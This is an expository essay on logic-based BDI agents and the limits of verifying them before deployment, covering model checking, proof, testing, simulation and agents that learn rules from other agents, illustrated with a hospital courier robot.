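# Logic-based agents that learn from other agents, and the limits of verifying them in advance

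## What a logic-based learning agent is, and what has to be shown about it

A software agent is a program that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. In a logic-based agent, the programmers write both knowledge and behaviour as logical facts and rules, and an interpreter executes those rules while the agent runs. The technique comes from logic programming, the tradition of the language Prolog. A large part of the appeal is that people can read the rules. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, adds that a logical proof of why the agent did something is easy to turn into an explanation in ordinary language.

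Some logic-based agents also learn from other agents by adding rules to their own program while it runs. They either receive these rules from another agent or infer them from what it did. This makes them hard to vouch for, because the check before deployment examined the program the designers wrote, which may differ from the one now running.

### Facts, rules and events

A fact states that something holds, for instance `sunny_day`. A rule states that something holds if other things hold. In `happy :- sunny_day`, the sign `:-` means "if", so the agent is happy if the day is sunny. To find out whether `happy` holds, the interpreter looks for a rule with `happy` on the left and tries to establish everything on the right. So far the program only answers questions and does not act on the world.

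To get an agent, language designers add events and actions. An event is anything the agent registers: a message or a sensor reading, but also a conclusion of its own. Costantini (1999), in *Towards Active Logic Programming*, did this for a language called DALI with very little new notation. Here is a reactive rule, with an ordinary rule below it:

```
rains_E :> open_umbrella.
open_umbrella :- have_umbrella.
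```

The suffix E marks an external event, and `:>` marks a reaction. When it rains, the interpreter tries to prove the right-hand side, which succeeds if the agent has an umbrella. It then moves the event to a store of past events, where other rules can refer to it. An ordinary rule about rain would instead list the conditions under which it rains.

Proactive behaviour needs no prompt from outside:

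```
happy :- sunny_day.
happy_I :> sing_a_song_A.
```

The suffix I marks an internal event and A an action. From time to time, the interpreter tries to prove `happy`. When the proof succeeds, the conclusion counts as an event and the agent sings, without having received a request. A list of the agent's possible external inputs therefore doesn't cover everything that can make it act.

Deliberation enters when there is more than one way to do something. In another of Costantini's examples, friends invite Anne to join them, and a reactive rule responds to the invitation by having the interpreter try to prove `go_out`. Two ordinary rules offer ways to do that:

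```
go_out :- go_by_car_A.
go_out :- take_the_bus_A.
```

A separate line, written with `:<`, gives the precondition for driving, which is that a car is available. Anne takes the car if there is one and otherwise takes the bus. Another rule treats her driving as an internal event and has her ask her friend Susan to join her, so the choice of transport has consequences that are not in the transport rules.

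### Beliefs, plans and the interpreter's cycle

Most agent languages organise such choices with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. In a program, the three terms name data structures. A belief is a stored formula, which may be false. A desire usually describes a state to bring about, and is called a goal once the agent pursues it. An intention is a plan that the agent has adopted and may have partly carried out. Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that decision theorists doubted the need for all three attitudes, while sociologists and researchers in distributed AI doubted that three were enough.

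Plans determine most of what an AgentSpeak agent does. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes a plan as having a triggering event, a context (conditions on the agent's beliefs) and a body of actions and subgoals. In one example plan, an agent that hears of a concert adopts the goal of booking tickets if it likes the artist. A second plan serves that goal. If the telephone is not busy, the agent looks up the venue's number, calls it and goes through the booking.

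In each cycle, the interpreter processes incoming messages and picks one event to handle. It collects the plans whose trigger matches the event (the relevant plans) and keeps those whose context follows from the current beliefs (the applicable plans). It chooses one applicable plan and adds it to the agent's intentions. Then it picks an intention, which need not be the new one, executes a single step of it, and removes whatever has finished. If no plan is applicable, the interpreter drops the event, although practical implementations normally start a failure routine at that point.

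Three of these steps require choosing an event, a plan or an intention. The AgentSpeak rules do not determine these choices, so the programmer supplies a selection function for each. DALI's original definition likewise lets the implementation determine how often and in what order to consider each sort of event. *GOAL-DTU* (2020) describes a contest system written in a third language, GOAL, in which the interpreter takes the first valid action it finds. A reader who knows every rule therefore still may not know what the agent will do, and a check has to cover either the actual selection functions or every choice they could make.

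AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, condenses an older system for executing ready-made plans into a small logic-based language. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, describes GOAL, a language that stores goals as descriptions of states to reach and picks actions by rules that test both beliefs and goals. DALI extends Prolog with the events and reactions shown above.

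A plain reactive rule does not record its purpose, which matters once agents start copying each other. For example, a rule that sends a robot to the charging station on a low-battery event does not include the goal of keeping its charge above some threshold. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) object that this purpose stays in the designer's mind, and they propose a plan format in which every reaction belongs to an explicit goal. They want to make code modular and let the agent reason about its own intentions. Anyone who takes over a rule from a stranger's program would have the same problem, since the rule comes without the reason for it.

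### A courier robot

The example that follows is constructed, and small enough to check by hand. A hospital courier robot carries items from a depot to a ward. Four things describe its situation at any moment:

- its place: depot, corridor, ward or isolation room
- whether it is disinfected
- whether it is carrying an item
- whether it is late

That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The initial program, P0, has seven rules.

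| Trigger | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | at the depot, not carrying | load the item |
| Goal: deliver | at the depot, carrying | move to the corridor |
| Goal: deliver | in the corridor, carrying | move to the ward |
| Goal: deliver | in the ward, carrying | hand over the item |
| Goal: return | in the ward, not carrying | move to the corridor |
| Goal: return | in the corridor, not carrying | move to the depot |
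| Own conclusion: late and carrying | none | send the ward a message |

Loading an item sets the goal of delivering it, and handing it over sets the goal of returning. The first rule is reactive and the last is proactive. The courier hardly deliberates, because P0 never has two plans for the same situation. The timetable determines whether the courier is late. No rule in P0 tests whether the courier is disinfected, because hospital staff decide when to disinfect it and when its disinfection has expired.

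The hospital's one strict requirement is that the courier must never be in the isolation room while not disinfected. The courier is in that room in eight of the 32 combinations, and four of those eight break the requirement. No rule in P0 takes the courier into the isolation room.

A second robot works the same floor. The isolation room has one door to the corridor and another to the ward, and this robot cuts through the room when it is late. This is safe because staff disinfect the robot before every shift, so its program doesn't need to check for disinfection before it enters. The safety of the short cut therefore depends on a hospital routine that the robot's rules don't mention.

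### A program that changes

Suppose the courier acquires a rule from the second robot. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2021) provides a general way to describe this change, called evolutionary semantics. The agent starts with a program P0. An outside event or the agent's own decision triggers a change from P0 to P1, a later one triggers a change from P1 to P2, and so on without a fixed end. Each program Pi has its own meaning Mi, roughly the set of conclusions that follow from it. The agent also has a history H, a time-stamped record of the events it has registered and the actions it has taken. The agent at stage i is the triple ⟨Hi, Pi, Mi⟩.

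The meanings are listed separately from the programs because the effect of a rule can depend on the rules around it. In Costantini's 1999 paper, an animal escapes from a predator by flying if it is a bird and not abnormal, where "not abnormal" holds as long as the program cannot prove otherwise. Adding a rule that classes penguins as abnormal stops the flying rule from applying to penguins, even though the flying rule's text is unchanged. A line-by-line comparison of P0 with P1 would show only one added rule that looks harmless, so finding the change in behaviour requires comparing M0 with M1.

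Costantini defines program change broadly: an agent moves from one program to the next even when it only adopts a goal and loads the matching plan. Such steps pose little problem for a safety check, since the first check could examine any plan that was in the library at deployment. Steps that bring in rules from elsewhere cause the trouble. *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, by Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in its agent design. The agent records what has happened as a matter of routine, but adding or deleting sets of rules takes a decision by a supervising layer, above the layer that does the ordinary work.

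They also point out that the sequence is not deterministic, because each step depends on what the agent meets in its surroundings and on choices it makes based on earlier experience. Two couriers that leave the factory with an identical P0 could have different programs by the end of the week, so there is no single P1 to compute and inspect beforehand.

An agent can describe the world only through what it has registered in its history, and it uses the most recent records to represent the present. If the courier is disinfected according to its latest entry, but the disinfection expired an hour ago, every rule that tests that entry will give the wrong answer, even though the logic is valid.

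### The verification problem

What has to be shown about such an agent? Costantini states the verification problem in a standard form. Given an agent Ag, an environment Env and a property ψ, decide whether ψ is achieved in every run of the agent. A run is one complete course of events from the moment someone switches the agent on, and it may go on for ever. In symbols, with Runs(Ag, Env) for the set of all runs of the agent in that environment:

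for every r in Runs(Ag, Env), r ⊨ ψ

where r ⊨ ψ means that ψ holds of the run r. Every part of this can go wrong separately. P0 keeps the courier out of the isolation room only in an environment where nobody wheels it in by hand, so a proof has to include some assumption about the staff. And Ag is ambiguous for an agent that learns. It may mean P0, frozen as delivered, or it may mean the agent with its capacity to turn P0 into something else. The second reading has many more runs, and a proof about the first leaves them out.

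Properties fall into two broad classes. A safety property, such as the hospital's rule about the isolation room, requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the courier handing over whatever it loads. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite moment, and the trace up to that moment proves it. No finite trace can refute a pure liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. An agent usually needs properties of both classes, because a courier that never leaves the depot breaks no safety rule but also delivers nothing.

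Researchers state such properties exactly in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In its linear form, a run is a sequence of states s0, s1, s2 and so on, and each operator is evaluated along the sequence, starting from the current state.

| Symbol | Reading | Holds in the current state if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds in the next state |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or in some later state |
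| G φ | always | φ holds now and in every later state |
| N φ | never | φ holds neither now nor in any later state |

"Never" is a convenience, since N φ means the same as ¬F φ ("not eventually") and as G ¬φ ("always not"). The courier's safety property reads

N (in_isolation_room ∧ ¬disinfected)

and the liveness property about loaded items reads

G (carrying → F ¬carrying)

that is, at every moment, if the courier is carrying something then at some point it no longer is. This property is weaker than it looks. A delivery next year would satisfy it, which is one reason why the logics used for monitoring attach time limits to the operators.

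If an agent changes its program, we also need to define when a plain statement is true at a given stage. In her 2024 paper, Costantini counts a statement as true at stage i when it follows from Pi, the program at that stage. A single formula can then cover all the programs in a run. However, the formula describes what the agent's program implies, which is only as accurate about the hospital floor as the agent's records are.

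Verification in this sense differs from testing, in which engineers run the agent through chosen scenarios and watch what it does. Testing can prove that the agent has a fault, but it covers only the runs somebody thought of. Costantini, following an earlier author, calls the method "by its very nature incomplete" because nobody can identify every critical scenario. The number of possible runs grows quickly even for the courier. If one of four things can happen outside it at each step (a request, a change in its disinfection status, a change in its lateness, or nothing), ten steps allow 4¹⁰ sequences of outside events, a little over a million. Model checking, a common method of verification in advance, avoids listing every sequence by searching the states the system can reach.

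P0 contains a fault that testing could easily miss. Under the plain AgentSpeak cycle, with no failure routine, its seven rules do not guarantee that every request eventually leads to a delivery. If a request comes up for handling while the courier is in the ward, the first rule is relevant, but its condition (at the depot, not carrying) is false. No plan is applicable, so the interpreter drops the event and the item never leaves the depot. A tester who always waits for the courier to get back before sending the next request will not see this happen.

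## Checking the initial program before deployment

A model checker would find the courier's dropped request without anyone thinking of the scenario first. It takes a description of a system and a property to check, searches every state the system can reach, and reports whether any run breaks the property. If one does, the checker returns that run step by step as a counterexample, so the designers can see what went wrong. Model checking is usually the first method to try on a small agent program, because the search is automatic once the description is written. Proof takes more ingenuity but can handle programs with too many states to search. Engineers can use testing when neither method is practical, or when they want to examine the physical robot along with its program.

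### Searching the courier's states

The search keeps a list of the states it has seen. It starts from the initial state, works out every state that can follow in one step, adds the new ones to the list, and repeats this for each of those until a round produces nothing new. For a safety property, the search only needs to check each state as it is added to the list.

The courier starts its shift at the depot, disinfected, carrying nothing and on time. We assume that only one thing changes at a time, and that the disinfection status and the lateness can change at any moment. The first round adds the three states that can follow this one: the courier has loaded an item, its disinfection has expired, or it has become late. The second round adds four more states. The seventh round adds the last state, in which the courier is in the corridor on its way back, late and no longer disinfected.

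The list then holds at most 24 of the 32 states, and fewer if, for example, the courier can never be late while empty-handed. The eight states in the isolation room never appear because no rule leads there, so P0 satisfies N (in_isolation_room ∧ ¬disinfected). Ten steps of outside events allow over a million sequences, but most of them lead to states already on the list.

A liveness property is harder to check because no single state violates it. The checker has to look for a run that ends in a loop in which the required event never happens. To check that every request eventually leads to a delivery, the model needs a fifth feature, whether a request is outstanding, which raises the maximum to 48 states. In the counterexample, the courier loads an item and takes it to the ward, where a second request comes up for handling and the interpreter drops it. The courier hands over the first item,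 returns to the depot and stays there forever, with the second request still outstanding.

The checker would also return a run that the designers would probably dismiss, in which the courier is holding an item and its status flips between late and on time for ever without the courier getting a turn to move. The model allows this run, which breaks the property that a loaded courier eventually unloads. The usual remedy is to assume fairness, meaning that if the courier can always take its next step, it eventually does. This assumption is sensible here, but it makes the result about deliveries depend on how the courier's computer shares out its time.

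### Translating the agent or running its own code

A person wrote the courier's four-feature model after reading the rules. The real program also has an event queue, a belief store and half-finished intentions, and a serious check has to include them.

One way to check an agent's initial program is to translate it into a language that an existing checker accepts. Costantini describes a technique that automatically translates a subset of AgentSpeak for either SPIN, a general-purpose checker, or Java PathFinder, which checks compiled Java programs. Lomuscio and colleagues built MCMAS, a checker specifically for systems of several agents. Its input file describes the agents and their environment. MCMAS grew out of work on a logic that combines time with knowledge. In that logic, a designer could require that a courier never enter a room without knowing that it is disinfected.

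The weakness is in translating the agent's program into a model for the checker. Costantini notes that people usually do at least part of this by hand, that it takes expertise, and that nothing guarantees the model matches the agent. If the translator leaves out a condition, the checker's answer will be correct for the model but may be wrong for the agent.

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by checking the program itself. Its agents are written in a version of GWENDOLEN, a BDI language whose interpreter is a Java program. Its checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), is a version of Java PathFinder adapted to such interpreters. AJPF explores every alternative as it runs the interpreter, which runs the agent's plans. The check therefore uses the agent's real functions for selecting events,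 plans and intentions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) adds that the check happens off-line, so it doesn't slow the agent down in operation.

AJPF still has to replace the outside world with something. The main example in Ferrando and colleagues' paper is a cruise control agent that receives four yes/no facts:

- whether it is safe to accelerate
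- whether the car is at the speed limit
- whether the driver is braking
- whether the driver is accelerating

Whenever the agent polls its sensors, AJPF generates all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of the four facts and follows each one as a separate branch. The agent polls again after each step of an intention, so the facts can change partway through a plan. Designers state properties with the usual temporal operators and a belief operator, B(a, φ), which means that agent a believes φ.

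### State explosion and the price of assumptions

The cruise control property reads

G (B(car, safe) → G F (B(car, safe) ∨ B(car, braking)))

In words, once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, it will always come back to believing either that it is safe or that it is braking. The opening condition is needed because the car starts braking only when it loses the belief that it is safe, so a car that never had that belief would never brake.

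The agent has one short page of code and sixteen possible inputs, yet the search covered 7,378 states. A state includes the agent's beliefs and its progress on each intention, and the inputs can change at any point in that progress. Each additional yes/no feature can double the number of states, and each additional agent multiplies it, which is known as state explosion. Four couriers with 32 states each have 32⁴ joint states, a little over a million.

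Verifiers fight state explosion by ruling out inputs that they believe cannot happen. Ferrando and colleagues made two assumptions about the cruise control: the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and the driver accelerates before the car reaches the speed limit. They did the same for an agent that takes a simulated Mars rover, Curiosity, around four waypoints. There, the property was that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe that it is patrolling the second with the mast closed and the arm open. The results on a computer with 16 GB of memory were:

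| Agent | Assumptions about the environment | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | none | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control | two | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| Curiosity rover | none | out of memory | did not finish |
| Curiosity rover | nine | 10,438 | 51 s |

The assumptions save a few minutes when verifying the cruise control. The rover can receive eight different beliefs from outside, which makes 256 combinations at every poll, and verifying it without assumptions produces no result.

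The assumptions can hide dangerous behavior, as the same paper shows. A driver should be able to overrule the software, so the researchers changed the program to let the driver accelerate even in unsafe conditions. Without assumptions, the property is now false, since a driver who keeps accelerating can stop the car from ever braking. The property is true if drivers are assumed never to accelerate when it is unsafe. The researchers then ran this program in a simulator, accelerated in unsafe conditions, and crashed the car. The logic was correct, but the assumption had excluded exactly the runs in which the program was dangerous. Their remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the agent runs.

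A designer should therefore read the list of assumptions as carefully as the property being checked. One assumption in the rover example is that the command to open the mast always works. This simplifies the search but is clearly false, because machinery on Mars can fail.

### Proof

A proof replaces the search with an argument that covers all states at once. For the courier, the argument can use an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the courier is in the depot, the corridor or the ward. It starts in the depot. Four of the seven rules move it, to the corridor, the ward, the corridor again and the depot. The other three load an item, hand one over and send a message, without moving the courier. If nothing else moves it, the courier is never in the isolation room.

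This argument doesn't depend on lateness or disinfection, so it would work just as well for a courier with a thousand more features or a delivery list of unlimited length, where a plain search might never finish.

For a full agent language, the verifier writes a logical formula that describes all possible executions and then derives the property from it. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque built CASLve, an environment for doing this with agents specified in their Cognitive Agents Specification Language. Costantini and a co-author instead formalised the DALI language and its interpreter, and proved that the interpreter is correct, meaning that it answers queries as the language definition requires. They also proved properties of DALI's communication protocols.

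The DALI result is about the interpreter that runs every DALI program, and by itself it shows nothing about a particular agent. But it fills a gap in the courier's proof, which assumed that the interpreter does what the rules prescribe. It is also useful for agents that learn, because a proof about the interpreter stays valid when the agent's rules change, as long as the interpreter stays the same.

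The standard objection to proof is that it takes too much human labour. Costantini writes that the complexity of the problem often makes human interaction necessary. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) thought deductive methods were less likely than model checking to produce tools that are both reasonably easy to use and applicable to real systems.

Both judgements predate AI systems that can write long proofs for a proof checker to confirm line by line. The checker tests each step regardless of who wrote it, so the labour of finding the steps is a much weaker objection in 2026 than it was. But someone still has to define the agent language and its interpreter formally, decide which assumptions about the surroundings are acceptable, and state the property to be proved. If a designer mistakenly writes the hospital's requirement as "never in the isolation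 room while carrying an item", a flawless proof of that sentence won't show that the agent meets the actual requirement. Mathematicians often start from definitions that others have used for decades, whereas the definitions for a new agent may be a week old. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't settle how much work a proof about a complete agent would take.

### How many tests would be enough

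Most engineers check their programs by testing them. Winikoff and Cranefield assessed how much assurance testing gives for BDI agents by counting the paths through a program. A path is one possible course of execution, including which plans the agent tries, in what order, and which actions fail. If thorough testing has to cover every path, it needs as many tests as there are paths.

In this model, the agent's program is a tree in which goals and plans alternate. Every goal has j applicable plans. Every plan above the lowest level has k subgoals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them, and a plan at the lowest level is just ℓ actions. The depth d is the number of layers of goals. As is standard in BDI systems, when a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal, and the goal fails only when all j plans have failed.

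Write S for the number of successful paths and F for the number of failed ones, with g for a goal and p for a plan. The counts are then:

```
S(p0) = 1
F(p0) = ℓ
S(gd) = sum for i = 1 to j of  F(pd-1)^(i-1) × S(pd-1) × j!/(j-i)!
F(gd) = j! × F(pd-1)^j
S(pd) = S(gd)^k
F(pd) = ℓ + (F(gd) + ℓ × S(gd)) × (S(gd)^k - 1)/(S(gd) - 1)
```

The formulas are easier to follow with j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1. A goal then has two plans. It succeeds if the plan tried first succeeds, or if that plan fails and the other succeeds, and the agent can try them in either order. That makes 2S + 2FS successful paths, where S and F are the counts for one plan. The goal fails if both plans fail, which can happen in 2F² ways. A plan with two subgoals succeeds in S² ways, where S is now the count for one subgoal. It can fail at its first action, first subgoal, second action, second subgoal or last action, which gives 1 + F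 + S + SF + S² failed paths. Working upwards from the lowest plans:

| Part of the tree | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at the lowest level | 1 | 1 |
| Goal, depth 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan, depth 1 | 16 | 31 |
| Goal, depth 2 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Plan, depth 2 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Goal, depth 3 | about 6.33 × 10¹² | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The tree at depth 3 is a small program, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Most of the growth in the number of paths comes from failure handling, which surprised Winikoff and Cranefield. If a goal failed as soon as one of its plans did, the same tree would have 128 successful paths and 614 failed ones. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 × 10⁹ paths, and typically far fewer.

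Failure handling also makes failures harder to find by testing. Suppose that each action fails 5% of the time in a tree with j = k = 3 and depth 3. The top goal then fails in 72% of runs without failure handling and in 0.81% of runs with it. This makes the agent much more reliable for its users, but a tester who watches random runs will see a failure only about once every 120 runs, even though about seven in ten of the possible paths are failures.

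Real programs are not such regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the paths in a workflow system with 57 goals that the car maker Daimler had built with BDI agents. The system has between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ successful paths, depending on how many actions they assumed in each of the lowest plans. They also tested the effect of excluding unrealistic runs in which almost everything goes wrong. With failures limited to a tenth of all actions, the larger regular tree still has around 10⁴⁸ successful paths.

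The weakness of the analysis is that it requires tests to cover every path, a stricter standard than most software has to meet. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) instead counts the tests needed to cover every branch, so that each choice in the program goes each way at least once. For the tree with 62 actions and more than 10¹³ paths, 141 tests are enough. An ordinary program of the same size needs at most 62, or 122 if a realistic share of its statements handle exceptions. The agent needed more tests than the ordinary program at three of the four sizes that Winikoff compared on this basis.

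Testing a BDI agent to the usual minimum standard, branch coverage, is feasible. The earlier conclusion that testing whole BDI systems is infeasible holds only for the stricter standard. The right standard depends on how much the agent's history matters. A plan may work when the agent tries it first but fail after another plan has stopped halfway and already moved the robot or used up a resource. Branch coverage doesn't require a test of that combination. Agents are supposed to recover from interrupted plans, so the stricter standard is closer to what a safety case needs, even though nobody can meet it by testing.

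A test of the courier with a single late delivery uses all seven rules of P0 and passes, but it misses the dropped request. Full branch coverage would include that case, because it requires a request that arrives when the first rule's condition is false. Costantini repeats Wallace's objection that nobody can identify every critical scenario. The path counts show that even a complete list might be far too long to run.

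### Testing in simulation

Simulation makes tests cheaper and lets engineers repeat a run exactly. But simulators usually define agents in their own, simpler way, so teams often write the agent twice, once for the simulator and once for the robot. As with a translated model, test results for the simulated version may not apply to the deployed one.

Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* that developers should be able to simulate the same program they will deploy. They connected JaKtA, a framework for BDI agents, to Alchemist, a simulator in which time jumps from one event to the next. The simulator controls the clock and the order in which agents act, while the agents' code stays the same. Developers still have to model the environment, as with any simulation.

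A less obvious difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. An agent senses, deliberates and acts in turn. If the simulator treats this whole cycle as a single event, nothing can change between sensing and acting. A real courier might sense that the corridor is clear, and a trolley might roll into it before the courier moves. The simulation would never produce this case. Baiardi and colleagues tried different mappings from the cycle to events on a simulated group of drones and report that the choice can give misleading results. A finer mapping takes more effort but can expose problems that a coarse one would miss.

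Luckcuck and colleagues propose a more direct test for a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The agent tries out the instruction internally, without carrying it out, and reports which condition prevents it. The inspector could check each safety rule this way before anyone connects the agent to a robot. The test is a design rather than a finished tool, and each answer covers only the situation in which the inspector asked. It would at least show whether the agent refuses for the right reason, which is easy to miss in an ordinary test.

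### Verifying decisions and leaving out the world

Simulation includes more of the world in the check, but the strongest case for verification in advance rests on leaving the world out and checking only the agent's choices. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask how anyone can be sure that a system that decides for itself what to do will be safe. A check of the program can establish that a courier never chooses to enter a room when it believes that it shouldn't. It can't guarantee that the courier will never be in the wrong room, because somebody might push it there.

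Ferrando and colleagues use AJPF with the aim of showing that the agent always tries to act as required and never deliberately picks an option that it believes leads to an unsafe state. In workshop slides, Fisher describes the result as knowledge of what the system tries to do and why, rather than of what it does.

The restriction makes the problem much smaller. A keynote paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, points out that a robot's physical movements are continuous and may have infinitely many states, while the agent's high-level choices usually involve a limited number of distinct ones. The agent rarely uses an exact sensor reading. Another part of the system monitors the sensor and alerts the agent when the reading passes a threshold. For example, the system might tell the agent only whether the courier's battery is low, not its voltage.

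It also makes the result more robust. If the check covers every combination of inputs, the result doesn't depend on a model of the hospital, and it holds even when events occur in an unexpected sequence, as long as they reach the agent as facts on the list. People already ask whether human operators would make the right decision with the information in front of them, and the check answers the same question about the agent. Luckcuck and colleagues design their whole system around this, with a BDI agent making the executive decisions and neural networks doing narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. A textbook by Dennis and Fisher includes complete GWENDOLEN tutorials for anyone who wants to try the method.

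Checking a robot's decisions against its beliefs can miss harm, because people get hurt by what a robot does, whatever it believed. Suppose the hospital's designers had given the courier an extra rule that lets it cut through the isolation room if it believes the room is disinfected. The decision property would be that the courier never chooses to enter while believing that the room is not disinfected, and AJPF would pass this program. If the disinfection then expired and nobody updated the record, the courier would enter the room and break the hospital's requirement, yet the result of the check would still be correct. P0 itself is safer, because it has no rule for entering the room under any belief.

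The objection shows that checking decisions is not enough to establish safety, but the check is still useful. Bad decisions and bad records have different causes, and it helps to know which has been ruled out. The hospital would need separate evidence that the record is accurate, perhaps from staff procedures or sensor tests.

A more awkward problem is the computation required. The argument is strongest when the agent may receive any combination of inputs, but the rover check ran out of memory under that condition. The check finished with the nine assumptions, but the proof then depended partly on how the world behaves.

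### What a passed check certifies

A pass establishes a statement of this form:

for every r in Runs(P0, E), r ⊨ ψ

This resembles the designers' original verification problem, except that E replaces the real environment. E stands for the inputs the check allowed and any assumptions about fairness or about actions succeeding. The property ψ is the formula as written, which may not be what the hospital meant. If ψ is about beliefs and choices, the result is too.

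For the courier, the certificate would guarantee that the robot is never in the isolation room while not disinfected, provided that it runs the seven rules of P0, the interpreter follows the definition used in the check, and nothing except those rules moves the robot. The certificate would not cover collisions in the corridor, since nobody stated a property about them. It would not cover deliveries either, and P0 does lose requests.

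Methods of checking an agent differ in how directly their results apply to the deployed agent. Results from checking a translated model apply to the agent only if the translation was faithful, whereas AJPF checks the agent's own code. A proof applies to anything that satisfies its formal description. Passed tests cover only the runs that were tested.

These checks all concern a fixed program. Costantini describes verification in advance as asking whether the rules an agent will follow are enough to guarantee the desired behaviour, whatever happens in an open environment. A result for the initial program, P0, therefore covers only P0's rules. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent needs verifying again when its plans change, although they hope to identify cases where replacing an action would not require rechecking the whole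 system.

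## Learning rules sent by another agent, and deciding whether to keep them

The quickest way for an agent to gain a new ability is to get the rules for it from an agent that already has them. *Conditional Learning of Rules and Plans by Knowledge Exchange in Logical Agents* (Costantini, Dell'Acqua and Pereira, 2011) describes a method for doing this, called learning by being told. The method is meant to address brittleness, the tendency of automated systems to fail when a situation differs even slightly from what their designers expected. If one agent has already worked out what to do, others can adopt its rules without repeating the work. They shouldn't adopt them blindly, so the method includes a test of whether each new rule is worth keeping.

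### How a rule reaches the agent

The process starts when an agent registers an event it has no rule for, fails to reach a goal, or needs a computation it can't perform. For example, an agent that guards a network router may notice what looks like an unknown attack, or recognise an attack but find that one step of its repair plan fails. Agents can often hand a task to another agent that knows how to do it, but the router's own agent has to do this job, so it asks for the rules instead.

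To find a source, the agent contacts a directory agent, which the prototype calls the "yellow rules agent". The directory lists what each agent specialises in, which knowledge it is willing to share and how reliable it has proved. The agent sends keywords to the directory and gets back a list of names. It picks one or more using the directory's reliability scores and its own experience.

The source sends the rule together with every other rule it depends on, directly or indirectly. For example, the reaction to rain shown earlier would arrive with `open_umbrella :- have_umbrella`, because the reaction can't succeed without it.

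The receiver then renames parts of the new rules to avoid clashes with its own. Suppose both programs use the word `abnormal`, as in the example of the penguins that can't fly. If the receiver changes the incoming word to `abnormal_7`, the new rules can't accidentally disable its old ones. But the names of events and actions have to match the receiver's, because a learned rule has to react to events the receiver registers and call actions the receiver can perform. The new rules can therefore still conflict with the old ones over what the agent does next.

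### The record and the trial

The receiver stores the new rules among its ordinary ones, where the interpreter can use them. It also writes a record for the supervising layer, which decides on changes to the program. Costantini and colleagues give two examples, a reaction to rain and a plan for getting to the airport:

| Part of the record | Reaction to rain | Airport plan |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `r1` | `toAirport` |
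| Purpose | Cope with rain | Be at the airport |
| Content | If it rains, open the umbrella | The steps of the plan |
| What must hold (`pos`) | Nothing in particular | The agent has spent at most 200 |
| What must not hold (`neg`) | The agent is wet | The agent has missed the plane |
| Deadline | None | 18:30 |

The supervising layer also keeps a log of the goals the agent has set, when each one succeeded, failed or ran out of time, and which events the agent did or didn't recognise. It periodically compares this log with the records. After one or more uses, the agent adds the rules permanently, deactivates them to try again in different circumstances, or discards them. The identifier in the record shows which rules to remove.

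Finally, the agent tells the directory whether the rules worked by sending a number that shows how much it trusts the source. The directory changes a source's score only after enough reports from reliable agents agree.

The trial takes place in real use. Costantini and colleagues reject simulation because it would take too long and might make brittleness worse. The worry about brittleness is presumably that a simulator covers only the situations someone thought to model. But a courier agent on trial in a hospital might do harm by entering the wrong room, which it could not do in a simulation.

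### The artificial fish

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once gave as an example of a mental handicap that a fish can't take swimming lessons from a more experienced fish. The case study for the method is an artificial fish that can. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe its state at time t:

```
hungry(t) = min(ΔT × a, 1)
fear(t)   = min(D / d(t), 1)
```

ΔT is the time since the last meal, and a is the fish's appetite. d(t) is the distance to the nearest visible predator, and D is larger for a more cowardly fish. Fear reaches 0.5 when the predator comes within 2D.

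The fish starts out with a rule for hunger: if it reaches 0.5 and there is no food, search for some. It has no rule for fear. The first time it registers fear, its supervising layer finds that the event is unknown and asks the shoal for help. Another fish sends this rule:

```
fear(X), X >= 0.5, nearby(predator) :> flee
```

The rule comes with the identifier #2, the condition that no predator should be nearby afterwards, and a time limit of 10 units. Before using it, the fish adds one more condition, `active(#2)`. To switch the rule off, the supervising layer only has to declare that #2 is no longer active. The rule stays in the program, so the fish can switch it on again later.

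The paper also describes how this trial can go wrong. Suppose a predator is nearby, fear is at 0.7 and hunger is at 0.6. The rules for fleeing and for finding food both apply, and if nobody has set priorities, the fish may go looking for food. Ten units later the predator is still there, the goal has timed out, and the supervising layer deactivates the rule for fleeing, so the fish has rejected a good rule without ever using it. If it also reports the failure, the directory receives a complaint about the fish that supplied the rule.

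Costantini and colleagues solve this by giving fear priority over hunger. That works for these two rules, but a designer would have to find the right priority for every rule the fish might learn. A more general remedy would be to log which rules ran and judge only those.

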